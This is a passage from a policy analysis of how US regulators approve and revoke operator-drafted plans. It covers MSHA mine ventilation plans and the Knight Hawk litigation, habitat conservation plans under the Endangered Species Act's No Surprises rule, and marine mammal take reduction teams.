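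Doubts arose after the operator of a different mine, Gateway North, asked in 2017 to extend its perimeter cuts from the approved 20 feet to 40 feet. The district manager, Ronald Burns, ordered a survey of the mine's ventilation, did not like the results, and decided to survey the two other mines in his district that used the method.

The survey team spent January 9 and 10, 2018, at Prairie Eagle. Because nobody could enter the cuts, the team pushed a probe with a 44-foot extension to the far end of each one, released smoke, and watched it by the light of two cap lamps fixed to the probe. Smoke drifted left or right if the air was moving, and rose to the roof and faded if it was still. According to Judge Henderson's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Secretary of Labor v. Knight Hawk Coal, LLC* (2021), the team tested 138 of the 615 deep cuts in that part of the mine and recorded no perceptible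 air movement in 57 of them.

The highest methane reading was 0.12 percent, well below the legal limit of 1 percent and the explosive level of 5 percent. Oxygen never fell below 20.2 percent, above the legal minimum of 19.5 percent.

MSHA worried about what would happen if more methane appeared. According to the Department of Labor, gas could build up in the deep cuts, and the mine's examiners could not check that the air was carrying it out, because nobody controlled the direction of the air through the worked-out areas.

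MSHA and Knight Hawk argued about this by letter from February to October. Knight Hawk objected to the survey report's definitions and accused MSHA of speculating. The only change it offered was to add a general description to the mine map of how air moved through each worked-out area. Burns later compared this to saying that the air went from A to Z without mentioning B or C. On October 22, he warned Knight Hawk that he would revoke the plan unless the company proposed something better. On November 14, he revoked the plan, approved an interim plan that excluded perimeter mining, and issued a technical citation.

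Burns's attempt to withdraw the approval failed, although he had gone about it in a measured way. His interim plan kept the mine open, in effect replacing a ban with a milder default. He had also told Knight Hawk that he would approve perimeter mining with 20-foot cuts, or 40-foot cuts if the company could show how to ventilate them.

The administrative law judge heard the case in the spring of 2019 and ruled in August that the revocation was arbitrary and capricious, finding three kinds of fault.

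- MSHA had relied on unreliable smoke tests and on a bias against perimeter mining.
- It had ignored the failure to use tracer gas, disagreements within its own team, and the legal requirement that a change should not leave miners with less protection. Tracer gas is a gas that a team releases in one part of a mine and then samples for in another, which shows airflow without anybody having to watch smoke in the dark.
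- Its explanation ran against the evidence, because it had not shown that the plan broke any regulation.

Witnesses from Knight Hawk testified that an MSHA engineer saw the smoke move, but that Dennis Beiter, the leader of the survey team, overruled her and had some of her notes rewritten. They said she was visibly upset. Beiter called his conversations with her clarifications and said he had been explaining proper technique. The judge found him evasive and unreliable, and concluded that he had actively suppressed disagreement. Beiter also admitted that the team could not always repeat its smoke results.

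The judge vacated the citation and reinstated the old plan, nine months after Burns had revoked it.

### The Commission divides

In July 2020 the Commission upheld the judge by three votes to two. Young, the dissenter in Prairie State, was now in the majority.

Rajkovich and colleagues accept that MSHA does not have to prove that harm is likely, but they hold that a manager who finds a plan unsuitable must identify some "plausible harm" to miners and support it with facts about the mine. MSHA's only stated concern was a build-up of methane, and it had found almost none. The roof and floor were mostly soft clay and limestone, so a rockfall was unlikely to cause a spark. The survey leader had conceded that air was passing through the area as a whole. In other forms of retreat mining, nobody can measure the airflow inside the collapsed areas, and MSHA does not ask operators to. The three commissioners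 saw no reason to require such measurements for a safer method, especially since examiners might have to enter old workings with deteriorating roofs to take them.

They also objected to a 2013 MSHA policy letter that widened the definition of a bleeder system. They argued that the letter changed the substance of the rules, so MSHA should have consulted the public before using it against a mine. MSHA denied that it had relied on the letter to find the plan unsuitable. The court in Prairie State had accepted the internal letter in that case because it saw the letter as guidance on how to judge each mine.

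Commissioners Mary Lu Jordan and Arthur Traynor dissented. They argued that the majority had invented a new legal test that conflicted with Prairie State, Mach Mining, and a 1996 decision in which the Commission refused to make MSHA prove that a hazard existed or was reasonably likely. They also thought the judge should have asked whether Burns's explanation was reasonable rather than examining his motives. They found the evidence of bias weak as well. Burns had approved perimeter mining at Gateway North, and Knight Hawk's own superintendent testified that he did not think Burns was trying to eliminate it. Beiter said the notes were rewritten because the engineer had recorded what company representatives saw, when her job was to record what MSHA saw.

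The dissenters' best point rests on the regulations, which require ventilation maps to show the direction of airflow in all underground areas and examiners to check that air is moving in the proper direction. A manager could reasonably think that examiners can't do this without arrows on the map showing the proper direction. The dissenters also mentioned a recent incident in which a driller broke through a mine roof and released methane, with one sample at 4.7 percent. Low readings on two days in January do not rule out a similar release.

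On the law, Jordan and Traynor seem to be right that a test of plausible harm requires more of MSHA than the earlier cases did. The majority had a fair reply on the facts, because the manager in Prairie State, unlike Burns, could point to a gassy seam.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Department of Labor asked the Commission and the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Commission's decision during the appeal, but both refused. In March 2021 the court ruled for Knight Hawk on narrower grounds than the Commission had used.

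Henderson assumed, because both sides agreed on it, that the court should ask only whether "substantial evidence" supported the judge's finding, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept, even if others would have weighed it differently. The unreliable smoke tests and the disagreements that MSHA had ignored met that standard. The court did not rule on the policy letter, the alleged bias against perimeter mining or the requirement of equal protection for miners. It also did not endorse the test of plausible harm. It held that any mistake by the Commission on that test made no difference, because the court was reviewing the judge's findings for itself.

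The court accepted that MSHA may treat perimeter mining differently from other methods. It also said that the low gas readings alone would not have been enough to reject the revocation, because methane can appear at any time. The readings counted against MSHA because its evidence on airflow was poor and they did not strengthen it.

Finally, MSHA asked the court to send the matter back for a fresh decision, instead of leaving the old plan in force, if it found the revocation unlawful. The court could not consider this request because the agency had not raised it before the Commission. A fresh decision would have let MSHA repeat the survey with tracer gas while the interim plan stayed in place. Instead, after more than two years of litigation, Knight Hawk got back the plan that MSHA distrusted. Nothing in the ruling appears to stop the agency from carrying out a better survey and trying again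 to revoke the plan.

### Why the two cases ended differently

In both cases the Commission formally applied the same lenient test to the district manager's decision. MSHA won in Prairie State and lost in Knight Hawk partly because only the judge in Prairie State believed its witnesses. On review, the Commission and the court deferred to each judge's findings of fact, which they rarely overturn.

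Timing also mattered. The Lively Grove mine did not exist yet, so the manager could justify caution by pointing to what he did not know. At Prairie Eagle, Burns confirmed that nothing had changed since 2010 except the survey, so MSHA needed the survey to be convincing enough to outweigh twelve years without a serious incident. This is another reason to expect the threat of revocation to weaken with time, since the drafter of an older plan has a longer record to show a judge.

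That record can be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a ventilation plan carried an alarming one-in-a-hundred chance of an explosion each year, a mine using it would still have an almost 90 percent chance of getting through twelve years without one. A clean record is poor evidence against rare accidents, though good evidence against frequent ones, but it will probably impress a judge in either case.

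MSHA can still revoke a plan. It lost this case largely because of avoidable mistakes, such as not using tracer gas and removing its team's disagreements instead of recording them. A revocation based on repeatable measurements would have stood a much better chance. But MSHA lost even after it had spent ten months explaining its concerns and had arranged for the mine to stay open, so an operator watching the case would have learned that it can refuse to revise its plan and win.

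### Crandall Canyon: an approval that MSHA could not justify

A manager can also demand too little, the opposite of what Prairie State and Knight Hawk alleged. At the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, MSHA approved changes to the roof plan that let the operator take coal from the thick barriers supporting the mountain above. On August 6, 2007, the workings collapsed and trapped six miners, who all died. Ten days later, a second collapse killed three rescuers.

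The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that MSHA could not show that it had made the right decision in approving the plan, or that the operator had not unduly influenced the process. The finding concerns MSHA's review and records, and does not by itself prove that a careful reviewer would have rejected the plan. But it is serious, because the arrangement depends on the manager judging the operator's draft independently.

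Operators have a strong incentive to challenge a manager who demands too much, and the technical citation gives them an easy way to do it. Miners can comment on a draft, but the technical citation gives them no way to challenge a weak plan the manager has approved, because that process starts when an operator mines without approval. The litigated cases are therefore much better evidence of how often managers demand too much than of how often they approve weak plans.

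Poor records also make approval harder to revoke, because an agency that did not write down why it approved a plan will struggle to explain what has changed.

### The proposal to end managers' discretion

On July 1, 2025, MSHA proposed to reduce the power of its district managers. One proposal would delete "any additional provisions required by the district manager" from the ventilation rules' list of what a plan must contain. A companion proposal, *Roof Control Plan Approval Criteria* (2025), would remove the managers' power to require additional measures in roof plans. Operators would still have to draft plans and get them approved.

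MSHA gives three legal grounds for the change to the ventilation rules.

1. Nothing in the Mine Act allows managers to add whatever provisions they like. After *Loper Bright*, the agency considers this reason enough to delete the clause.
2. Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, officials who use significant discretion in important work must be appointed in a particular way, and district managers are not. MSHA cites *Lucia v. SEC*, a Supreme Court decision of 2018.
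3. A provision that a manager adds to a plan is in effect a new rule for one mine, enforceable by civil and criminal penalties. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consult the public before they make such rules.

The third ground revives a complaint from the 1970s, when operators feared that inspectors would use plans to impose new standards without following the procedure for making general rules. The D.C. Circuit addressed that fear in Zeigler but still treated approved plans as binding. In Prairie State, MSHA successfully defended the opposite of its present position, and the court accepted that negotiations over a plan could serve the same purposes as public consultation.

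The first ground looks weaker than MSHA suggests. The Mine Act's section on ventilation plans requires a plan to show "such additional or improved equipment as the Secretary may require" and any other information the Secretary may require. MSHA's proposal quotes the beginning of that section and stops before those words. The omitted words do not settle the matter, because they give the power to the Secretary and do not mention district managers. But if the difficulty is who holds the power, the government could appoint the managers differently or have a senior official confirm the extra provisions, without abolishing the power.

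MSHA estimates that the benefits would be small, a total saving of $46,395 a year, or about $216 per mine. It assumes that half of the 774 ventilation plans submitted each year, or 387, need revision only because the district manager asks for it. For each revision, it counts one hour of a supervisor's time, at $95.72, plus clerical work, copying and postage. MSHA gives no source for its assumption that half the plans are affected and has asked for comments on the number.

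These figures leave out the most important effects of extra provisions, which are the costs a mine might incur by buying equipment or cutting coal more slowly, and the value of any deaths or injuries prevented. MSHA lists other benefits without quantifying them, including faster approvals, more predictable requirements and greater coal production. If managers do change half of all plans, their discretion strongly influences how American mines operate, and $46,395 is a poor measure of what would be lost or gained by ending it.

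Stephen Turow, who spent about three decades as a Labor Department attorney and represented MSHA on roof plans, filed a letter opposing the changes. WKYU's *Trump's mine agency wants to strip power from its own safety managers* (2025) reports his view that the present system has saved countless lives and is not broken. He expects the government's push for more coal to send miners into thinner seams and more dangerous conditions in Appalachia, where plans fitted to each mine would matter more. His prediction of more injuries and deaths is an expert opinion without a numerical estimate, but he has firsthand knowledge of the system and is arguing against the agency he used to represent.

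MSHA had also proposed limiting managers' discretion over training plans, and two safety firms, MSHA Safety Services and N-Compliance Safety Services, wrote in support. One commenter, a former trainee inspector, recalled that instructors at the agency's academy taught the standards and then told the class to do whatever their district manager said. The firms complained of delays, surprise citations and requirements that varied between districts, whereas Prairie State had objected that its manager was too uniform. Both complaints can be fair, since a manager can impose the same requirements on every mine in a district while the manager of a neighboring district imposes different ones.

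Supporters of the change could reasonably reply to Turow that MSHA can still write stricter general rules if mines become more dangerous. But general rules take much longer to write than a provision for one mine, and Congress chose individual plans because mines differ.

It is unclear how much a manager could still demand after the change. A ventilation plan would still have to state the minimum quantity of air reaching the working section and suit the mine, so a manager might be able to refuse 9,000 cubic feet a minute as unsuitable even without the power to add provisions. But some hazards will call for a measure that is not on any list. A manager who can add that measure doesn't have to choose between accepting a weak plan and refusing it. Without that power, managers might refuse more plans, but they might also accept more weak ones, since a refusal stops or delays mining and invites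 a legal challenge.

The proposals have moved slowly. In January 2026 MSHA head Wayne Palmer told a House committee that the agency would continue with its whole package of changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Mine Safety Chief Commits to Regulatory Overhaul Plan* (2026) reports. In June the agency published four final rules from the package, which AIHA's *MSHA Removes Requirements It Says Are Outdated, Not Applicable* (2026) lists as covering conveyor belts, flame safety lamps, diesel emissions and blacksmith shops. The proposals on district managers had met more resistance. According to National Law Review's *What MSHA's Deregulatory Push Means for Surface Mines*, commenters feared that they would weaken oversight at mines where local conditions call for more than the basic rules.

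MSHA (2026) then reopened the record and held online hearings on the roof proposal on September 15 and on the ventilation proposal the next day. It accepted written comments until September 30, and by early October it had not issued a final rule for either proposal.

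## Habitat conservation plans under the US Endangered Species Act

MSHA reviews every mine's ventilation plan twice a year and can ask for changes. By contrast, once the federal government has approved a conservation plan for land with endangered animals on it, it promises not to ask the landowner for more land, water or money for as long as the permit lasts, which may be decades.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harassing, harming or killing it. Until September 2026, federal regulations counted serious damage to habitat as harm if it actually killed or injured wildlife, for example by preventing animals from breeding or feeding. A builder could therefore break the law by clearing land, even without touching an animal.

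In 1982, Congress amended the Act to let a landowner who drafts an acceptable habitat conservation plan obtain an incidental take permit. The permit allows some otherwise prohibited harm to protected animals during lawful work such as logging or building. Congress took the idea from a plan that landowners and local governments had written for San Bruno Mountain in California, to protect the habitat of two butterflies while development went ahead.

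### The tests for a permit

The plan must describe the harm that the work will probably cause, the steps the landowner will take to limit and offset it, the money available for those steps, and the alternatives the landowner rejected. The Fish and Wildlife Service reviews plans for species on land, and the National Marine Fisheries Service reviews those for marine species. After hearing public comments, the agency must issue the permit if it finds that:

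1. the harm is incidental to a lawful activity and not its purpose;
2. the applicant will minimize and mitigate the harm as far as practicable;
3. the applicant will ensure adequate funding for the plan;
4. the harm will not noticeably lower "the likelihood of the survival and recovery of the species" in nature.

The agency can also insist on other measures that it considers necessary.

Under the Act itself, the agency "shall revoke" a permit if it finds that the holder is not complying with the terms. This duty applies only once the agency has made that finding, and a federal court in California held in 2005 that the agency has discretion over whether to investigate. The agency can therefore avoid having to revoke a permit by not looking for breaches.

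A landowner without a permit may not harm protected animals, but prosecutors rarely enforced this rule against people who destroyed habitat. *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Kempthorne* (Sullivan, 2007) mentions a count by Congress's auditors of only eight successful prosecutions nationwide between 1988 and 1993. Many landowners could reasonably expect to avoid prosecution even without a plan.

### The No Surprises rule

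Another disadvantage of early plans was that regulations from 1985 required permit holders to agree to change them later if the species needed it. The government issued only 14 permits in the program's first decade.

The Clinton administration announced the No Surprises policy in August 1994 to make the permits more attractive, and turned it into a regulation in 1998. The agencies gave their reasons in the Federal Register's *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances (“No Surprises”) Rule* (1998). More than half of all listed species had 80 percent of their habitat on non-federal land, and thousands of acres of habitat were disappearing each year. The agencies hoped that certainty about costs would persuade landowners to write plans.

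By one tally, 755 public commenters opposed the rule and 38 supported it as drafted. Scientists who met at Stanford University in 1997 warned that new diseases, droughts and fires are inevitable over the decades a permit can last, and that species would be lost if nobody could change the plans.

The rule distinguishes changed circumstances, which the drafter and the agency could reasonably have anticipated, from unforeseen circumstances, which they could not and which seriously worsen the condition of a species. A fire in a fire-prone area is a changed circumstance. The agencies give the eruption of Mount St. Helens as an example of an unforeseen one.

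| Event | What the agency can require of a holder who is following the plan |
|---|---|
| A changed circumstance that the plan provides for | The measures in the plan |
| A changed circumstance that the plan leaves out | Nothing extra without the holder's consent |
| An unforeseen circumstance | Adjustments to existing conservation work, at no extra cost to the holder |

For example, if a plan combines captive breeding with predator control, and one turns out to work much better, the agency can ask the holder to shift effort toward it but cannot ask for a larger budget.

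The middle row of the table gives the drafter a reason to leave foreseeable problems out of the plan. The agencies reply that they can refuse a plan that omits them, but the reviewer has to notice the omission before approval, because it will be too late afterwards. The agencies can also write adaptive management into a plan, meaning changes that both sides agree in advance to make if monitoring shows the plan is not working.

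The assurances last only while the holder carries out the plan, so they lapse if a major part, such as the funding, is missing. San Diego's regional plan depended partly on a bond measure, and the Fish and Wildlife Service could remove species from the permit if the money did not arrive in time. This is a useful intermediate sanction because the holder loses only part of the permit.

The promise is unusually generous. Federal hazardous waste permits last at most ten years, and the Environmental Protection Agency can change their terms when new information appears. The wildlife agencies acknowledged this difference in 1998, when they dropped a proposal to give permit holders further legal protection from enforcement.

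### When the Service can revoke a permit

Before 1999, the Fish and Wildlife Service could revoke a permit if the local population of a species declined so far that continuing the permitted activity would be "detrimental to maintenance or recovery of the affected population". In June 1999 it adopted the Permit Revocation Rule, which allows revocation on narrower grounds. The Service reissued the rule with almost the same wording in December 2004 (*Endangered Species Act Incidental Take Permit Revocation Regulations*, Federal Register).

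If the holder breaks the terms of the permit, for instance by not paying for monitoring, the Service can suspend it. The Service can then revoke the permit if the holder does not correct the problem within 60 days. A few other general grounds still apply, such as a change in the law.

The Service can revoke a fully compliant holder's permit only if continuing the activity would fail the fourth statutory test, on the survival and recovery of the species, and nobody has remedied the problem. The Service called this "an unlikely action of last resort". In most cases, it expected to spend between a few days and a few months looking for a remedy.

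The Service argued that the standard for revoking a permit should match the standard for issuing it. This is reasonable in principle, but revoking a permit is harder. An applicant must satisfy the Service on all four tests. To revoke the permit of a holder who has complied, the Service needs evidence that the fourth test is no longer met, and it must first try to solve the problem without charging the holder.

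### An example: a new disease

Suppose a timber company has a 50-year permit covering a rare salamander. The permit allows it to log 8,000 acres. The company manages another 2,000 acres as a reserve, where it spends $200,000 a year on predator control and captive breeding. In the fifteenth year, a previously unknown disease starts killing the salamanders.

The Service must show, using the best data available, that the circumstances were unforeseen. It considers how much of the species' range the plan affects, how much the plan protects, and how important that part of the range is. If the company owns only 2% of the range, the Service will probably leave the plan unchanged.

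The Service can now tell the company to spend less on predator control and more on captive breeding, as long as the total stays at $200,000. If the salamanders also need another 1,000 acres, costing $5 million, the company does not have to pay. The Service can ask the company to volunteer, buy the land itself, or look for help from a state or a charity. But the Service depends on Congress for money, and the No Surprises rule does not require it to take any particular step.

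If nobody pays, the Service can revoke the permit even though the company has kept all its promises, but it must first find that further logging would appreciably reduce the species' chances. It cannot revoke the permit on this ground if the disease would wipe out the salamanders whether or not the company logs. Under a reading that a court accepted in 2007, it also cannot do so if logging would delay the species' recovery without endangering its survival.

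The threat of revocation also affects whether the company volunteers to pay the $5 million. Suppose the permit is worth $20 million to it. If the company were sure the Service would otherwise revoke the permit, it would pay. If it thinks the chance of revocation is one in ten, its expected loss from refusing is $2 million, so it will refuse. The government's promise not to demand more money is therefore worth most to landowners who do not expect the government to revoke permits.

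### The Sage Council litigation

In July 1998 several environmental groups and the Spirit of the Sage Council, a coalition of Native Americans, community groups and others, sued over the No Surprises rule. They argued that it prevented the agencies from changing permits when a species needed more protection. The government argued mainly that the plaintiffs should wait and challenge a particular permit.

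The Service adopted the Permit Revocation Rule in June 1999, about a month before a scheduled hearing. The government then used the rule to defend No Surprises, arguing that the Service could still revoke a permit if an unforeseen event put a species in jeopardy. The plaintiffs suspected that the Service had rushed the rule to help its case. Lawyers in the agency's own department had worried about the lack of public notice, and one message called it a "stealth rule".

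In December 2003, Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the Permit Revocation Rule in *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Norton* because the Service had not properly consulted the public. The government claimed that the rule merely explained a power it already had, but Sullivan found that it gave permit holders a new right, because they could now keep permits that the Service could have revoked under the old standard. He also sent the No Surprises rule back to the agencies, since the government had relied on one rule to defend the other, but he did not decide whether either rule violated the Endangered Species Act.

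The Service kept offering assurances, with a clause to preserve the rest of each permit if the courts rejected the assurances. The plaintiffs returned to court, and on June 10, 2004, Sullivan barred the Service from giving new assurances until it completed a proper rulemaking on revocation, with a deadline of December 10. In the meantime, the older and broader revocation standard applied to all the Service's incidental take permits.

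The Service published the new rule on the deadline. It had received about 250 comments, most of them favorable, and had deleted only the requirement that a remedy come "in a timely fashion". In 2005 an appeals court dismissed the government's challenge to Sullivan's orders as moot because the Service had already complied with them.

Sullivan finally considered the substance of the case in August 2007. The plaintiffs mainly argued that a "conservation" plan has to conserve species, which the Act defines as bringing them to the point where they no longer need its protection. The Service, they said, should therefore be able to revoke any permit that prevents recovery. The government replied that its revocation standard repeated the test Congress had set for issuing permits, and that landowners would not write plans without some certainty.

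Sullivan agreed with the government. He reasoned that the specific tests for a permit require landowners to limit the damage they do but not to help a species recover. He read "survival and recovery" to mean that an activity fails the fourth test only if it threatens both. On this reading, the Service could issue a permit that made recovery less likely, and did not have to revoke one for that reason alone.

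A good objection to this reading is that a species cannot recover without surviving, so its likelihood of survival and recovery is the same as its likelihood of recovery. Suppose a species has a 90 percent chance of surviving and a 40 percent chance of recovering. If logging cuts the chance of recovery to 20 percent without changing the chance of survival, the likelihood of "survival and recovery" has halved. Sullivan instead treated survival and recovery as having two separate likelihoods that must both fall, as an existing regulation did. He noted that two other district courts had taken the opposite view of whether plans must promote recovery, but he found their reasoning thin.

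The plaintiffs also asked how the Service could promise certainty while keeping the power to revoke. Sullivan accepted the Service's answer that revocation was a last resort and made permits only slightly less secure. The government needed revocation to be likely enough to protect species, but not so likely that landowners would stop writing plans.

This ruling may be easier to challenge now because Sullivan relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. As a trial court decision, it also does not bind other courts. Sullivan was reviewing the rules themselves, whereas the judges in the mining cases were reviewing decisions to revoke particular permits.

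### Whether landowners need assurances

By April 2002, the government had issued 379 permits with No Surprises assurances, covering about 30 million acres and more than 200 species. The agencies credited the policy with an "immediate and dramatic increase" in permits.

The assurances probably helped increase the number of permits, but other things had changed too. CP&DR's *'No Surprises' Ruling Throws Habitat Plans Into Limbo*, an article in a planning newsletter, dates the first increase to 1995, when the Clinton administration began promoting the plans in the hope of discouraging Congress from rewriting the Act. Comparing permit numbers before and after 1994 therefore cannot separate the effect of the assurances from that of the campaign.

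The western Riverside County plan in southern California covered 1 million acres and 146 species. The Service was about to sign it when Sullivan banned new assurances, so the county had to choose between waiting and accepting a permit without them.

The county received the permit on June 22, 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal Balances Environment, Construction* (2004), it had spent $11 million and several years on the plan. Developers would pay $1,600 for each new home toward buying up to 153,000 acres of reserves, and could build homes and roads on about half a million acres.

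Borre Winckel, who led the local builders' association, said the program "doesn't work" without the assurances, but also that builders would rather have the permit immediately and try to get the assurances back later. The county official who had largely designed the plan called the assurances critically important in the long term. Dan Silver, an environmentalist, cared more about getting a good plan at the start than about a surprise in 40 or 50 years.

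The county's decision shows that a drafter may accept a permit without assurances once it has done the work, but not that the county would have started the work without them. The government was already offering assurances as a matter of policy when the county signed the planning agreement in 1997, and by 2004 the county could not get its $11 million back.

The county also had good reason to expect the assurances to return. The permit included language for adding them quickly if they became lawful again. Six days after it was signed, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Revised Directive Concerning “No Surprises” Litigation* (2004) gave regional offices a similar clause for other permits, under which the assurances would return automatically. The Service had until December to finish its new rule. The Riverside permit runs for 75 years, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's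 *NCCP Plan Summary*, so going without assurances for six months was a small risk compared with going without them for the whole term.

A better test would be to offer similar landowners different assurances before they start drafting their plans. Some commenters on the 2004 rule suggested a similar approach, with stronger assurances for plans based on better science. The Service preferred to give every approved plan the same assurances and vary the length of the permit. A shorter permit does limit how long the government is bound by a mistake.

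### Whether the plans work

The case for a permanent promise is stronger if the plans are sound from the start. For *Using Science in Habitat Conservation Plans* (Kareiva et al., 1999), a team from eight universities examined in detail 43 of the 208 plans that the agencies had approved by August 1997. The team found that drafters often lacked basic information about the species and that monitoring was often inadequate. *The Scientific Foundations of Habitat Conservation Plans* (Harding et al., 2001) analyzes the same plans quantitatively, so the two studies' samples are not independent.

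Poor monitoring is especially harmful in this system because the Service has to prove that circumstances were unforeseen, and it needs reliable evidence about the species to revoke a permit from a holder who has complied. A drafter who collects little data makes it harder for the Service to do either. In 2000 the two agencies issued guidance that called for new plans to include biological goals, monitoring and, where appropriate, adaptive management. The reviews covered plans from the 1990s, so they do not measure how much the guidance helped.

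*Endangered Species Conservation on Private Land* (Langpap and Kerkvliet, 2012) compared the recovery status of species with and without habitat plans and found that the plans had a positive effect. This is more direct evidence than a review of documents, but the status ratings came from the Fish and Wildlife Service and were fairly crude. Species with plans may also have received more attention for other reasons, which statistical controls can only partly account for. The study compared having a plan with not having one, so it does not show whether plans with assurances do better or worse than plans the government can change.

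### How often the Service has revoked permits

By September 27, 2004, the Service had approved 470 plans and issued 737 permits under them. According to its own count in the Federal Register, none had required revocation.

If each permit had even a 0.4 percent chance of being revoked by then, the chance of seeing no revocations would have been only about 5 percent, so revocation was very rare. But this does not show how likely the Service was to revoke a permit after finding a serious problem, because it did not report how many serious problems it had found. Many of the permits were also only a few years old, and harm to a species can take decades to appear. The figure leaves out suspensions, permits from the National Marine Fisheries Service and everything since 2004, so it is weak evidence of how the Service would treat an older plan that was failing.

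The No Surprises rule makes revocation less likely by requiring the Service to look for other remedies first. Some of those remedies cost the Service money, and the permit holder can refuse to contribute. The permitted activity can continue in the meantime.

### A weaker default since 2026

The biggest recent change affects the ban on harming protected animals, which gives landowners a reason to want a permit. In a final rule published on July 14, 2026, and effective September 14, the two agencies removed the definition of "harm" from their regulations (Federal Register, 2026). They no longer treat habitat damage, by itself, as illegal harm to a protected animal.

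A landowner whose project affects only habitat will generally no longer need an incidental take permit, according to National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* (2026). The Interior Department will also stop including conditions aimed solely at habitat in new permits. Projects that need federal approval or funding still face separate limits on damaging habitat the government has designated as critical.

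It is not clear how much of the permit system will remain. An internal Fish and Wildlife Service memo limits "take" to acts purposefully directed at a particular animal, according to Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of “Harm”* (2026). Little incidental harm seems to fit that description. In the rule's text, posted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the agencies' example of incidental take is people fishing for a common species who inevitably catch an endangered one. That leaves a use for the permits, but a much smaller one than regulating how people log forests or build suburbs.

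The Service has also ended the standard set of automatic protections for species it lists as threatened after August 20, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). Landowners will have less reason to write plans for these species unless the Service adopts specific rules to protect them.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) states that existing permits remain valid and unchanged, and the agencies pointed to the No Surprises regulation as protection for their holders. But a landowner needs little protection from new federal demands about habitat if the agencies no longer think the law supports the old ones. The agencies are also considering whether to revise the rules on habitat plans, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition*.

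State law can keep a plan in effect in the meantime. California approved the western Riverside plan separately in 2004, and the new federal rule leaves state protections in place. Twenty-one state attorneys general have sued to overturn the rule. If they succeed, landowners who cleared habitat without a permit may turn out to have needed one.

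## Fishing plans drafted by stakeholders to protect marine mammals

Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, fishers have to write their plan jointly with scientists, officials and the environmental groups that might otherwise sue them. A landowner, by contrast, can write a habitat plan alone, and critics comment on it afterwards.

The plans deal with bycatch, the whales, dolphins and other marine mammals that fishing gear accidentally kills or seriously injures. Since 1994, section 118 of the Act has required the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS, also called NOAA Fisheries) to set up a take reduction team for each "strategic" stock that interacts with a fishery where bycatch is frequent or occasional. A stock is a group of animals of one species that share an area and interbreed. It is strategic if it is endangered, threatened or depleted, is declining towards one of those states,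 or is losing more animals to people than it can sustain.

### How a team writes a plan

Team members must be experts on the animals or on the fishing practices that harm them. They include federal and state officials, fishery managers, scientists, environmental groups and people from every fishery that catches the stock. The Act calls for an "equitable balance" between those who use the resource and those who do not. Members are unpaid and meet in public.

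The timetable is short when deaths are at or above the sustainable limit, according to NOAA Fisheries' *The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 as Amended* (2025).

1. The team has six months to submit a draft plan, which it must develop by consensus. If it cannot agree, it reports the options it considered and the views of the majority and the minority.
2. NMFS publishes the draft within 60 days, with proposed regulations and an explanation of any changes it wants.
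3. If the team submits no draft, NMFS must publish a plan of its own within eight months of the team's formation.
4. The public has up to 90 days to comment, and NMFS then has 60 days to issue the final plan and regulations.
5. The team and NMFS meet every six months to monitor the results, and NMFS must amend the plan if it falls short.

NMFS approves a plan by turning it into regulations that bind the whole fishery, so no single boat has a plan approval that NMFS could revoke. If the plan fails, NMFS can tighten the rules or close fishing grounds.

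### The limit on deaths

The Act also gives each plan a numerical target. The potential biological removal (PBR) is the largest number of animals, not counting natural deaths, that a stock can lose in a year and still reach or keep a healthy size:

PBR = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

The recovery factor lowers the limit for stocks that are in trouble or poorly understood. McDonald's doctoral thesis, *A Social and Ecological Evaluation of Marine Mammal Take Reduction Teams* (2014), lists a limit of 0.9 for the North Atlantic right whale in 2011. NMFS normally assumes that a whale population can grow by at most 4 percent a year, and it uses a recovery factor of 0.1 for endangered species. With those values, a limit of 0.9 corresponds to a minimum population of about 450 (450 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.9).

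People could not kill even one right whale a year, with ropes or ships, without exceeding the limit. The limit for harbor porpoises in the Gulf of Maine was 625.

A plan must contain measures that NMFS expects to bring bycatch below the limit within six months. The long-term goal is to reduce bycatch within five years to a level that NMFS has set at a tenth of the limit. For right whales, that would be about one death every eleven years. The Act lets NMFS consider the fishery's economics in pursuing the long-term goal, but has no such provision for the six-month target.

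A numerical limit is much easier to check than the vague tests for a habitat plan, but only if somebody has counted the animals. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 113 stocks that had no team and were not listed as endangered, threatened or depleted. GAO's *National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008) reports that 39 lacked either a limit or an estimate of how many animals people killed. Of the other 74, roughly 48 had population estimates less precise than the fisheries agency's guidelines recommended.

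### How the default changes the bargaining

NMFS writes a plan when the team does not, so each side has to compare the team's draft with what the agency would probably impose. If the old rules stayed in place instead, fishers could refuse every proposal and go on fishing as before.

Suppose that, by default, NMFS would close an area for part of the year, which would cost the fleet $10 million and save eight dolphins. The fishers know that a different net would save nine dolphins for $4 million. They and the environmental groups would both prefer the net, so the fishers have a reason to mention it. An unwelcome default ordinarily has this effect, but here the environmental groups also have to agree and can question the fishers' claims about the net.

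The bargaining can still fail if the fishers expect a mild plan from NMFS and the environmentalists expect a strict one, because there may be no draft that both prefer to waiting for the agency's plan. NMFS says it may also base its own plan on the team's deliberations, so if a fisher describes a workable but expensive method, the agency may require it without the fisher's agreement.

A fleet that would have to spend $4 million a year under any reasonable plan also gains from delay, because it saves that much for each year without one. Of the five teams subject to the deadlines, GAO found that NMFS had set up three late, by three months to more than five years. Two teams submitted their drafts late, one because it struggled to reach consensus and the other because an important member died a week before the deadline. NMFS published none of the five proposed plans on time and only one of the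 final plans. Fishers who have seen this record have less reason to fear that the agency will act quickly if they stall.

Teams also need to trust that NMFS will respect their agreements. One provision of the harbor porpoise plan let the agency change agreed measures without the team's consent, and McDonald found this had caused hostility and mistrust. She still thinks the search for consensus mostly kept people negotiating and made them more willing to accept the result.

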